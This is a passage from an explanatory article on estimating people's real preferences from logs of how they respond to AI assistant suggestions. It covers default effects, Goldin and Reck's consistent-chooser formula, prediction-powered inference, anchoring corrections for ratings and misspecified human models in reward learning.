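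People who like an offer may also be more likely to respond, in which case weighting by job or age isn't enough. Schnabel and colleagues had the same problem because people mainly rate songs they enjoy. For the Yahoo data, they compared the ratings people had volunteered with a small sample of ratings for random songs. The assistant's engineers could similarly follow up with a random sample of organisers until nearly all of them answer. If half of that sample would accept, then about 500 of the original 1,000 organisers would have accepted and about 500 would have declined. Since 200 accepted and 100 declined, the propensity to respond is about 40% (200/500) for people who like the offer and 20% (100/500) for those who don't. The engineers can use these propensities to weight later responses, as long as people's habits stay the same.

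### Alternatives the person didn't have in mind

Even a clear acceptance is hard to interpret if the engineer is wrong about which alternatives the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and don't mind paying more for fewer peanuts.

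Suppose the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to care about packaging or value for money, and assumes people pick what they prefer 90% of the time. If it believes the shopper saw both packets, the purchase raises the probability that they care about packaging from 50% to 90%. If it knows they saw only one, both explanations predict the purchase equally well, so the probability stays at 50%.

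Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grid worlds, where a robot learned from a route that a simulated person had chosen. They varied the routes the person could choose from and the routes the robot believed were available. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of options.

| What the robot got wrong | Average regret |
| --- | --- |
| It knew the best route, but missed some of the person's options and added others | −0.001 |
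| It included all the person's options, but also a better one the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| It missed some of the person's options and added others, including a better one | 2.059 |

The last case is so harmful because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person picked the better of two poor routes through lava, and the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys. But such failures were rare. The median regret was zero in every case, and a few extreme results among the 24 trials raised the average.

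The team also proved that some errors cancel out. If the person would choose the same option from either set, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first, the expected regret is zero. Real mistakes probably aren't so balanced, since people tend to overlook the same things, such as options at the bottom of a menu.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming a large set of options, because this makes the worst case less likely. But the robot then counts every option the person overlooked as one they turned down, as in the peanuts example. When people accept or reject suggestions, a company can often do better by recording what was on the screen, though it still won't know what else the person had in mind. An organiser who accepts the proposal to share notes with the whole team may have wanted to send them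 only to two absent colleagues, but not known that this was possible.

### The influence that remains

Weighting estimates how many people would accept an option if the system showed it to everyone. In the example, half of the managers and researchers would accept a task list if the assistant offered one. Some of them might never have asked for one and might accept it only because doing so takes one click.

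In the trial with the meeting notes, the assistant chose its proposals at random, so there was no selection to correct. Weighting would not change the gap between the sharing rates, which were 65% with a proposal and 56% without one.

Weighting can help to estimate what people would prefer unaided if the system sometimes makes no suggestion and records the probability of making none. Suppose the assistant often makes no suggestion to experienced organisers but rarely does this with new ones. The engineers can weight the choices made without a suggestion, as they weighted the managers and researchers, to estimate what all organisers would choose unaided. If the log contains no choices made without a suggestion, they need a model of how the suggestion changes the answer.

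## Recovering preferences when accepting takes less effort than rejecting

When a system always suggests something, its log contains no unaided choices. Suppose the office assistant's engineers had run their trial without a no-suggestion group. They would know only that 65% of organisers share their notes when the assistant proposes sharing, and 40% when it proposes privacy. From those two percentages, they could still estimate what three quarters of the organisers prefer, if they accepted four assumptions about how people respond. Whether the assumptions are safe depends partly on why people go along with suggestions.

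### Why people stay with the preset option

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by 27 percentage points on average, about as much as the assistant's proposals do. But the effect varied widely. The default clearly made people more likely to choose the option in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and made them less likely to choose it in two.

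Default effects have several likely causes. Switching from the default takes effort, and a person in a hurry may never consider the alternative. Some people read the preset option as a recommendation. Others treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders judge how strongly some of these causes would operate in each study, given its design. Defaults had larger effects where they looked more like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs. The effort of switching made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because the coders had to guess from descriptions and few of the studies varied the effort much. Governments vary it more. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a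 box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) estimates that added inconvenience changes behaviour by 0.67 standard deviations, though this estimate comes from only five results and has a range of 0.14 to 1.19.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence for inattention. In four experiments, defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and the default's advantage was trivial or absent when they took longer.

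The average effect may be too high if researchers publish mainly their successes. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Adjusting for the apparently missing studies raised their average from 0.68 standard deviations to 0.80, but they urge caution because the results differ so much between studies.

Later corrections covered nudges in general, which are changes to how a choice is presented, meant to steer people without restricting them. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reduced the average effect in a large collection of nudge studies from 0.43 to 0.04. They gave no separate figure for defaults. In the closest category, nudges that change the structure of a choice, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of 0 to 0.43, so the data don't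 settle whether an average effect remains. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found averages close to zero, but named defaults as an exception. They cited Jachimowicz and colleagues for that exception, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) in turn criticizes the corrections for assuming that true effects spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, because few published studies find that a nudge backfires, many such results must have gone unpublished. But if most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones, the published record would look much the same even if no results were missing. Default effects are probably real and often large, but they vary so much that engineers should measure the effect in their own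 system rather than rely on an average.

### When people have to type the correction

Beck and colleagues randomly varied how much effort rejecting took, so their experiment is better evidence about effort than the coders' guesses. Participants who had to type in the right emissions figure corrected the AI less often.

Yet accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the researchers found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics. People who had to type rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. A company that looked only at accuracy would miss that the requirement made people accept more, which matters to anyone who treats acceptance as approval. How far the changes cancel out depends on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven scored figures contained an error, and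 with a higher share of errors, the missed ones would have lowered accuracy more.

The researchers expected first impressions to matter too. They made the AI's first three figures either all correct or all wrong, but this had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. People's general attitude to AI, measured in a separate survey a week earlier, mattered more than this first experience.

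Some acceptances probably had little to do with effort or trust. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped figures but only 31% of the reporting-rule violations. Many who accepted a violation may not have known that anything was wrong. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how often people would have made the same mistakes alone.

Researchers can check each acceptance of an emissions figure against the correct answer. When an organiser shares the meeting notes, there is no correct answer to check against, so engineers can only infer what people prefer from their choices.

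### People who choose the same thing either way

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show how much such choices can reveal about preferences. Their method relies on consistent choosers, people who would end up with the same option whichever one the system suggested.

Let D = 1 if the assistant proposes sharing and D = 0 if it proposes privacy. Let Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) be what organiser i would choose under each proposal, coded 1 for sharing the notes and 0 for keeping them private. The engineers see only one of these choices, Yᵢ, and never see Yᵢ*, the option the organiser prefers. The method makes four assumptions.

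| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separability | The proposal doesn't change which option an organiser prefers | Yᵢ* does not depend on D |
| Exogeneity | Which proposal organisers see is unrelated to how they would respond | (Yᵢ(0), Yᵢ(1)) is independent of Dᵢ |
| Consistency | An organiser who would choose the same option under both proposals prefers that option | If Yᵢ(0) = Yᵢ(1), then Yᵢ = Yᵢ* |
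| Monotonicity | Nobody shares only when the assistant proposes privacy | Yᵢ(1) ≥ Yᵢ(0) |

Some organisers share their notes even when the assistant proposes privacy. By monotonicity, they would also share if it proposed sharing, so they are consistent choosers, and by the consistency assumption they prefer sharing. Conversely, any consistent chooser who prefers sharing would share when the assistant proposes privacy. Of the organisers who see that proposal, 40% share. Because the assistant picks its proposals at random, the engineers can infer that 40% of all organisers share whichever option it proposes. By the same reasoning, 35% of all organisers never share, because 35% of those who see a proposal to share keep their notes private. The remaining 25% follow the proposal.

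Writing Ȳ(0) and Ȳ(1) for the two sharing rates, the share of consistent choosers is

Ȳ(0) + 1 − Ȳ(1) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75

and the share of them who prefer sharing is

Ȳ(0) / (Ȳ(0) + 1 − Ȳ(1)) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 53%

Nobody has to see both proposals, and the engineers never find out which individuals are consistent. Goldin and Reck illustrate the formula with the same two percentages, which in their example are the shares of customers who let an internet company use their data.

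The formula also shows that the option with the higher acceptance rate is the one that more of the consistent choosers prefer. Organisers accept the proposal to share notes 65% of the time and the proposal to keep them private 60% of the time. Each rate includes the consistent choosers who want that option and all the followers, so 65 = 40 + 25 and 60 = 35 + 25. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels out the followers and leaves 40 − 35.

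Each acceptance rate overstates its option's support among consistent choosers, which is 53% for sharing and 47% for privacy. Among all organisers, each rate is the most support its option could have, and it matches the actual support only if every follower wants that option. The two rates add up to 125%, so at least one must be too high.

Ranking two close options takes a lot of data. With 460 organisers per group, the 53% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the engineers couldn't be sure that most consistent choosers prefer sharing. They would need nearly 1,500 organisers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 65% and 60%.

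### What the followers want

If s is the share of followers who prefer sharing, the share of all organisers who prefer it is

0.40 + 0.25·s

Since s could be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 40% and 65%. The two sharing rates can't narrow this range. Sharing has majority support only if more than 40% of followers want it.

The simplest way to get a single figure is to assume that followers prefer sharing at the same rate as the consistent choosers, which gives 53% for all organisers. But in the original trial, 56% of organisers shared when they saw no proposal. If those unaided choices show what organisers prefer, then 0.40 + 0.25·s = 0.56, where s is the fraction of followers who prefer sharing, so s is 64%. The simple estimate would then be 11 points too low for the followers and 3 points too low overall.

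Some people go along with suggestions in general, perhaps because they are busy or new to the job, and these followers may want different things from other people. Others may follow a suggestion because the outcome matters less to them than the effort of changing it. If organisers who want privacy tend to care a great deal about it, while those who want to share would merely find sharing convenient, followers will mostly be people who want to share.

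Engineers can adjust for traits they have on record. They estimate the preferences of consistent choosers separately for each kind of person, then assume that followers of the same kind want the same things. For example, if records show that half the organisers are new to the company, engineers would use the consistent choosers among them to estimate what the new followers want, and do the same for the other half.

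| | New | Experienced | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share when the assistant proposes privacy | 42% | 38% | 40% |
| Share when it proposes sharing | 82% | 48% | 65% |
| Follow the proposal | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer sharing | 70% | 42% | 53% |

New organisers are more likely to follow and to want to share. Most consistent choosers are experienced, so the overall 53% gives experienced organisers too much weight. The company has equal numbers of new and experienced organisers, so weighting the two groups equally gives (70 + 42) / 2 = 56%. The adjustment is exact here because, in these invented figures, followers and consistent choosers with the same experience want the same things. It would fail if followers cared less about the outcome than colleagues with the same experience, and those who cared less were more likely to want to share.

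In that case, engineers can use what Goldin and Reck call a decision-quality instrument, which changes how likely people are to follow a suggestion without changing what they want. For example, the assistant could let a random half of organisers overrule its proposal with one click and require three clicks from the rest.

| | Three clicks | One click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always share | 40% | 49% |
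| Never share | 35% | 41% |
| Follow the proposal | 25% | 10% |

The easier screen turns 15% of organisers from followers into consistent choosers. The share who always share rises by 9 points, so 60% (9/15) of these organisers prefer sharing. The possible range for the share of all organisers who prefer sharing narrows from 40–65% to 49–59%. The 10% who still follow may prefer sharing at a different rate again, so narrowing the range further requires an even easier screen or an assumption about how the pattern continues.

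Goldin and Reck give an example in which such a change reverses the majority. Consistent choosers rise from 75% to 95% of customers, but only a quarter of the new consistent choosers favour data sharing, so support for it among all consistent choosers falls from 53% to 47%.

The estimate is imprecise when the instrument changes few people's behaviour. Even with 1,000 organisers in each of the four groups, the 60% estimate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, according to the formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018). The instrument must also not change preferences. Extra time to decide seems to weaken the effect of defaults, but an organiser who uses it to reread the notes may find a reason to keep them private.

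Goldin and Reck tried their method on the records of 9,887 employees at a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998 the firm began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% among people hired before the change and 85.9% among those hired after it. This makes 63.2% of employees consistent choosers, of whom 77.7% prefer to enrol. Between 49.1% and 85.9% of all employees prefer to enrol.

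The followers in this firm clearly differed from the consistent choosers. Employees who earned over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent choosers than those who earned less than $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimate that 71% of followers and 75% of all employees prefer to enrol. When they instead assumed that, among otherwise similar employees, only those who cared little about the outcome followed the default, the estimates fell to 56% and 69%. Both pairs of estimates use the same records, so the 15-point gap for followers comes entirely from the assumption about why they follow the default.

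The groups least interested in enrolling were also the most likely to leave within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions, so their choices seem to reflect a sensible reason and not only short-sightedness. In the pension data, followers were less keen on enrolling than consistent choosers, but in the office example they are keener on sharing, so an engineer can't assume in advance which way followers lean.

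### How well the assumptions suit AI suggestions

Exogeneity fails in most working systems, because they choose suggestions to fit the person. Suppose half of all organisers want to share, nobody follows a proposal against their wishes, and the assistant guesses each person's wish correctly 80% of the time. Then 80% of those who see a proposal to share will share, and so will 20% of those who see a proposal for privacy. The formula would classify 60% of organisers as followers, although there are none, because accurate guesses produce the same pattern as strong influence.

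Random proposals solve this, and so does weighting responses by the recorded probability that each person would see the proposal they saw, if everyone had some chance of seeing each proposal. Without either, engineers can sometimes use a change in the system, as Goldin and Reck did with the pension plan. If only some offices get a version that proposes sharing, engineers can use the other offices to estimate how sharing would have changed anyway, provided that it would otherwise have followed the same trend in all of them.

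Separability fails when people learn something from the suggestion itself. Goldin and Reck thought it unlikely that employees had taken automatic enrolment as advice, because employees who had not been automatically enrolled didn't move their contributions to the new default rate. Organisers could more plausibly take a proposal as advice when it comes from an AI assistant that has processed the whole meeting. An organiser may then sincerely prefer sharing after one proposal and privacy after the other, so there is no single Yᵢ* to find. Showing the same facts with both proposals removes part of the problem. Whether the rest counts as distortion depends on which preference the engineers set out to estimate. The engineers could also tell organisers that the assistant chose its proposal at random, which would remove the hint and probably leave fewer followers.

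The consistency assumption fails when people make the same mistake under both proposals. An organiser who always clicks the left-hand button seems to prefer sharing if "share" is always on the left. Engineers can fix this by also varying the position and comparing the two screens that most strongly favour opposite choices. One proposes sharing and puts it on the left, while the other does the same for privacy. The left-clicker accepts both proposals and so counts as a follower. This usually widens the range for all organisers but makes it more reliable. It doesn't reveal mistakes that are the same on every screen, such as not realising that "the whole team" includes outside contractors.

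Monotonicity rules out contrarians, people who share only when the assistant proposes privacy. Some users may well react against an AI in this way, and in two of the results that Jachimowicz and colleagues collected, a default drove away more people than it attracted. A few contrarians change the estimate for consistent choosers only slightly. If 5% of organisers are contrarians, 35% always share and 30% never do, the formula estimates that 53% of consistent choosers share, when the true figure is 54%. The formula adds contrarians equally to those who always share and those who never do, which always pulls its result towards 50%. Contrarians reject both proposals, so they don't affect the difference between the two acceptance rates, which still ranks the options correctly for consistent choosers.

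Contrarians widen the range for everyone much more, because their preferences are unknown as well. If 5% of people are contrarians, the range widens from 40–65% to 35–70%. If the engineers can't put any limit on the number of contrarians, it becomes 5–100%. They should check whether sharing falls in any subgroup when the assistant proposes it, since a fall would prove that some people are contrarians. In the pension data, enrolment rose in every group, but a group with many followers could still include a few contrarians.

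Many AI suggestions also have no opposite. A programmer who rejects a line of code hasn't chosen a particular alternative, so there is no second suggestion to compare. But the method extends to options with a natural order. If organisers can send notes to the attendees, the team or the whole company, engineers can apply the formula first to whether the notes go beyond the attendees, and then to whether they go beyond the team.

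### Whether to judge the followers at all

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) takes a stricter approach, which Goldin and Reck describe as drawing conclusions only from choices that a person makes consistently. An organiser who shares under both proposals prefers sharing, but we learn nothing about the preference of one who follows whichever proposal is made. This approach doesn't require guessing what followers prefer or assuming that there are no contrarians, since contrarians would be visible too.

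The drawback is that engineers have to observe each person under both proposals. Pension records rarely allow this, but an office assistant deals with the same organisers every week and could vary what it proposes. The comparison would still be imperfect, because meetings differ and one week's proposal may influence the next week's choice.

Researchers can relax the strict rule if they know of a situation in which people choose what they really prefer. Goldin and Reck doubt that such a situation exists for most default effects. The assistant's engineers might use the choices people make when the assistant proposes nothing, but only if the screen requires a choice. If notes stay private until the organiser does something, making no proposal has much the same effect as proposing privacy, and the 56% would be too low.

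Goldin and Reck's main objection is that the strict rule leaves out followers, the people whose behaviour depends on the suggestion. If followers have no real preference, as some psychologists believe, the 53% is the final answer. But if they do have one, it should decide what the assistant proposes, because consistent choosers get the option they want either way, though it may take them a few clicks. If 64% of followers prefer sharing, always proposing sharing leaves 9% of all organisers with the option they didn't want, while always proposing privacy leaves 16%.

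## Estimating the pull of a suggestion and removing it

When people simply follow a suggestion, their choices can't show what they want, so any estimate from a log in which everyone saw a suggestion depends partly on assumptions. A modest number of answers given without a suggestion can replace some of those assumptions. Engineers can use these answers to measure how far the suggestion shifted people's choices, then subtract that shift from the whole log. If they also vary the suggestion at random, they can try to work out what each person would have answered without it.

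### Subtracting the average shift

Suppose the office assistant has proposed sharing the notes at 50,000 meetings, and organisers shared them 65% of the time. The engineers now pick another 1,000 organisers at random. Each of them first says what to do with the notes, then sees the proposal to share, and then decides. Of these organisers, 12% move from privacy to sharing and 3% move the other way. The proposal has therefore raised sharing by 9 points, and the corrected share is

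65% − (12% − 3%) = 56%

The standard error can be calculated by scoring each organiser's change as +1, −1 or 0. The variance of these changes is 0.12 + 0.03 − 0.09² ≈ 0.142, so the standard error is √(0.142 / 1,000), or 1.2 percentage points. The log's own sampling error, about 0.2 points, adds almost nothing. The engineers could ignore the log and use only the 1,000 first answers, 56% of which favour sharing, but that estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points. They would need about 1,740 unaided answers to match the paired correction's precision. Pairing helps because 85% of organisers give the same answer twice, so the changes vary less than the answers.

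Statisticians developed the general method for a different purpose. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine-learning predictions with a small set of reliable "gold-standard" labels. As *PERRY* (2025) explains, the estimate of an average has two parts:

(average prediction in the large dataset) + (average of true answer minus prediction in the small dataset)

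Here the influenced responses serve as the predictions, and the organisers' first answers are the gold standard. The predictions can come from any model, even a poor one, because the small dataset measures their error. But the organisers who answer twice must resemble those in the log and see the same proposal.

Poor predictions can still make the estimate less precise. Suppose 30% of organisers move towards sharing and 21% move away. The average shift is again 9 points, but the standard error rises to 2.2 points, which is worse than using the unaided answers alone. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, solves this by choosing a weight λ from the data, where 0 ignores the log and 1 counts it fully. In the original example the best weight is about 0.73, which lowers the standard error from 1.2 to 1.1 points. In the second example the best weight is close to 0.

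Engineers should account for all this when they decide how many people to ask. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan a study as if predictions were gold-standard labels will collect too few real labels. For a standard error of 1 point, the assistant's engineers need about 1,420 organisers who answer twice, however many responses the log contains.

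### When the first answer changes the second

People who have just stated a choice may stick to it. Radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's answers mostly did. If the same happens with the meeting notes, the paired organisers will move less than the organisers in the log did. Suppose they move by only 4.5 points. The corrected share is then 60.5%, and the standard error does not reflect this bias.

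The engineers can detect this by comparing the paired organisers' second answers with the log. Both groups saw the same proposal, so about 65% of each should share. If only 60.5% of the paired organisers do, the first question has affected the second answer, and the engineers should rely on the first answers alone.

The engineers can also avoid asking anyone twice. They fit a model to the log to predict an organiser's response from details such as the meeting's subject and the number of people present. They then apply the model to all the meetings, including a separate no-suggestion sample, and use that sample to measure the model's average error. This gives a more precise estimate than the no-suggestion sample alone if the details predict the responses well, but otherwise it helps little.

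The corrected 56% is an average, so it doesn't show which organisers shared their notes only because of the suggestion. Engineers can calculate separate corrections for new and experienced organisers if they have enough paired answers from each group, but a company that wants to train a model on individual responses needs a finer correction than one per group.

### Working back from a rating

The linear anchoring model describes each response as a mixture of the person's own value and the suggestion:

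r = (1 − w)·v + w·s

Here r is the rating a person gives, v is the rating they would have given unaided, s is the suggestion and w is the anchor weight. Some evidence supports the linear assumption, since ratings of jokes moved roughly in proportion to how far researchers had altered the displayed prediction.

Suppose a music app shows some listeners a predicted rating of 2 for a song and others a predicted rating of 5, chosen at random. The average ratings are 2.9 and 4.1. Because the predictions were random, the difference comes from the suggestion:

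w = (4.1 − 2.9) / (5 − 2) = 0.4

v = (2.9 − 0.4 × 2) / (1 − 0.4) = 3.5

The engineers can now correct individual ratings. According to the model, a listener who saw a 5 and gave the song 4.4 stars would have given it (4.4 − 2) / 0.6 = 4 stars without the suggestion.

Such corrections can do more harm than good, because people differ in how far they follow suggestions. A listener with an anchor weight of 0.1 who thinks the song deserves 3 stars gives it 3.2 after seeing a 5. The formula assumes a weight of 0.4 and returns 2 stars, so a rating that was 0.2 stars too high is now one star too low. Someone who saw a 5 and gave 1 star gets a corrected rating of −1.7, which isn't on the scale. If anchor weights are unrelated to taste, these errors cancel out across listeners and the average of 3.5 is still right. Engineers can estimate individual weights for people who have rated many songs after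 random suggestions. For everyone else, they have to use estimates close to the average weight.

Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies noise by two thirds. On a scale of whole stars, the gap between a 3 and a 4 becomes about 1.7 stars after the correction.

Yes-or-no choices need a different formula. Engineers might assume that each proposal shifts the log-odds by the same amount in its own direction. The log-odds of sharing are 0.62 when the assistant proposes sharing and −0.41 when it proposes privacy, so the estimate without a proposal is the midpoint, 0.11, or 53%. But 56% of organisers shared when they saw no proposal, so the proposal for privacy evidently pulls harder than the proposal to share. Engineers couldn't have detected this from the first two results alone, because the model fits any two percentages perfectly. Ratings have the same problem, since two suggestions always yield some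 w and some v. Engineers need a third suggestion, or a no-suggestion sample, to test whether the straight line is right.

### When the suggestion is always the best guess

Most apps display the system's best guess at the rating rather than a random number, and that guess depends entirely on the system's data about the listener and the song. Suppose the app always predicts 4 for a certain kind of song, and listeners then rate those songs 3.7 on average.

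| Assumed anchor weight w | Implied unaided rating v |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 |

Every row fits the data exactly. Adding songs for which the app predicts different ratings doesn't help determine w, because how much listeners like those songs may differ too. For any assumed w, the engineers can choose a value v for each kind of song that reproduces the ratings, so no number of further ratings will rule out that w.

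Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove this for predictions that influence what they predict. For instance, a bank's forecast that a customer will default may lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the forecast is a fixed function of the customer's data, nobody can tell from the records how much of the outcome is due to the forecast and how much to the customer. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare the problem to a regression on two perfectly correlated variables.

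In the model, an analyst who ignores the influence makes an error once the company changes its system. The error grows with the strength of the influence and with the difference between the old and new predictions. If w is 0.4 and a new version of the app predicts one star more for a song, the song's ratings will rise by 0.4 stars even though nobody likes it more.

Randomness solves the problem, but only for suggestions that the system sometimes shows in a given situation. If the app adds up to half a star of noise to its predictions, engineers can learn how listeners respond to slightly different predictions, but must guess how they would respond to very different ones. Banks can't easily assign interest rates at random, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also look for situations where a fixed rule is enough.

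The pull of a suggestion can be estimated when the suggestion switches at a threshold. If the assistant proposes sharing whenever it puts the chance of acceptance above 50%, meetings at 49% and 51% are nearly alike but get opposite proposals. A jump in sharing between them measures the pull. This estimate applies to meetings near the threshold, and extending it to others requires assuming that a proposal has the same effect at every meeting.

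Engineers can also estimate the pull of a prediction when people's own ratings and the app's predictions follow different patterns. Suppose the ratings listeners would give on their own change with a song's length along a straight line, while the app's predictions follow a curve. Any curve in the ratings they actually give must then come from the predictions. But engineers rarely know what pattern people's own ratings would follow. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using such estimates for small changes to a system and not for large ones. All of these methods require a record of the prediction each person saw.

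### Cleaning up old ratings

A company with years of stored ratings would like to correct them without running an experiment, but the team that measured the pull of displayed ratings got discouraging results when it tried this. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2014) compared an algorithm that adjusts ratings after people submit them with rating screens designed to reduce anchoring. It calls the algorithmic approach "very problematic", most likely because anchoring differs so much between users and items. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* (Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius, 2024) similarly found that historical ratings alone are unlikely to be enough to remove the bias, and proposed two methods that use additional information a platform can collect.

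Those findings are consistent with the problem of the fixed suggestion. A table of old ratings usually doesn't include the predictions people saw, and even when it does, it has little random variation from which to estimate w.

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and describes another attempt, from 2017, that does rely on historical ratings. It assumes that people conform to earlier ratings that are close to an item's real quality but react against ones that are far from it. The method predicted new ratings somewhat more accurately, though nobody had tested the assumed reaction in an experiment. If people do react this way, the linear model fails for extreme suggestions, because w becomes negative there.

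The review also describes experiments with real purchases in which raising a displayed prediction by one star raised the price people would pay for a song by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. A correction may therefore be needed even when the suggestion and the response use different scales, such as stars and cents. When a screen showed both a personal prediction and an average rating from other users, the two together shifted responses about as much as either did alone, so an engineer who subtracts both effects will overcorrect.

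Preventing the bias has worked better than correcting it afterward. None of seven ways of displaying a predicted rating removed the bias, although graphical displays weakened it. But seeing a list of recommended items without predicted ratings had no discernible effect on people's later ratings. A company that can leave out predicted ratings may therefore have no bias to correct.

### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

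The anchor weight is a very simple model of human error. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they act, have studied richer models for longer. They usually assume noisy rationality, the model with the number β in which people mostly choose the better option and otherwise err at random.

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman showed in 2015 that this can fail badly, because people repeat the same mistakes. Suppose a learner assumes that an organiser picks the option they prefer 80% of the time, and starts with no idea which option that is. The organiser wants privacy but, out of habit, accepts the proposal to share at five meetings in a row. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that they prefer sharing by four, so the learner ends up 99.9% sure of the wrong preference. Evans and colleagues instead inferred people's preferences and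 biases together. They modelled specific biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead, or giving so much weight to immediate rewards that people abandon their own plans.

This works only if the engineer models the right bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various known biases and compared a robot given the correct bias with one that assumed noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong type of error did far more damage than the errors themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a distant one. The robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. When the robot was given the correct type of bias, irrational behaviour sometimes made preferences easier to infer.

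A model of human error will never be exactly right, so engineers need to know how much a small mistake in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed tiny biases, chosen to do as much damage as possible, that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the reward. They also showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

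Both possibilities appear in the linear anchoring model. If the true anchor weight is w and the engineer uses ŵ, the corrected rating is off by

(w − ŵ)(s − v) / (1 − ŵ)

Overestimating the pull by 0.05 causes a much larger error when the pull is strong. If the suggestion is 2 stars above the person's own value, using a pull of 0.45 when the truth is 0.40 gives an error of about 0.2 stars, while using 0.95 when the truth is 0.90 gives an error of 2 stars. When people barely depart from the suggestion, their ratings contain so little of their own opinion that no correction can reliably recover it.

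### Deciding which answers to trust less

Two papers from 2026 deal with mistakes that vary from one answer to the next. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give each comparison its own β when they train a reward model. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

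β = σ(k·(θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

The team tested this on questions that have a right answer and a tempting wrong one. In the training data, simulated raters preferred the wrong answer three times out of four. A language model answered 42.4% of new questions correctly before any training, about 1.7% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the variable β. A fixed β can't help because rescaling all the scores still leaves the wrong answer ahead three to one, whereas with the variable β, three labels at 0.05 count for less than one at 0.95.

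The gain depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 types of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types on which it was little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. The judge was also tested on questions with right answers, whereas whether to share meeting notes has no right answer. A judge that treats every acceptance of a proposal as a sign of anchoring would just give more weight to the organisers who reject proposals. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people said. An engineer who can randomise suggestions can measure how strongly they influence people instead of guessing.

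That influence may also change during the day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress or exhaustion could shift the preferences of people who rate chatbot answers. Random shifts would average out over many ratings, but if poor working conditions push most raters in the same direction, collecting more ratings won't remove the shift. This is a hypothesis, and the paper includes a plan for testing it. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from people who label harmful content, and datasets rarely record how long a rater had been working.

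Suppose raters have an anchor weight w of 0.2 in the morning and 0.6 at the end of a shift. A company that runs its randomised test only in the morning will correct the end-of-shift ratings far too little. It should spread the test over the working day and estimate w separately for different hours.

### Why behaviour can't settle what counts as a mistake

All these methods begin with someone's assumption about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't learn what counts as a mistake from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and must infer both R and p.

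To make the task as easy as possible, suppose the learner already knows exactly what an organiser would do in every situation. Four explanations predict the same behaviour:

| What the organiser wants | How the organiser decides |
| --- | --- |
| Sensible handling of the notes | Mostly well, but sometimes goes along with a proposal |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
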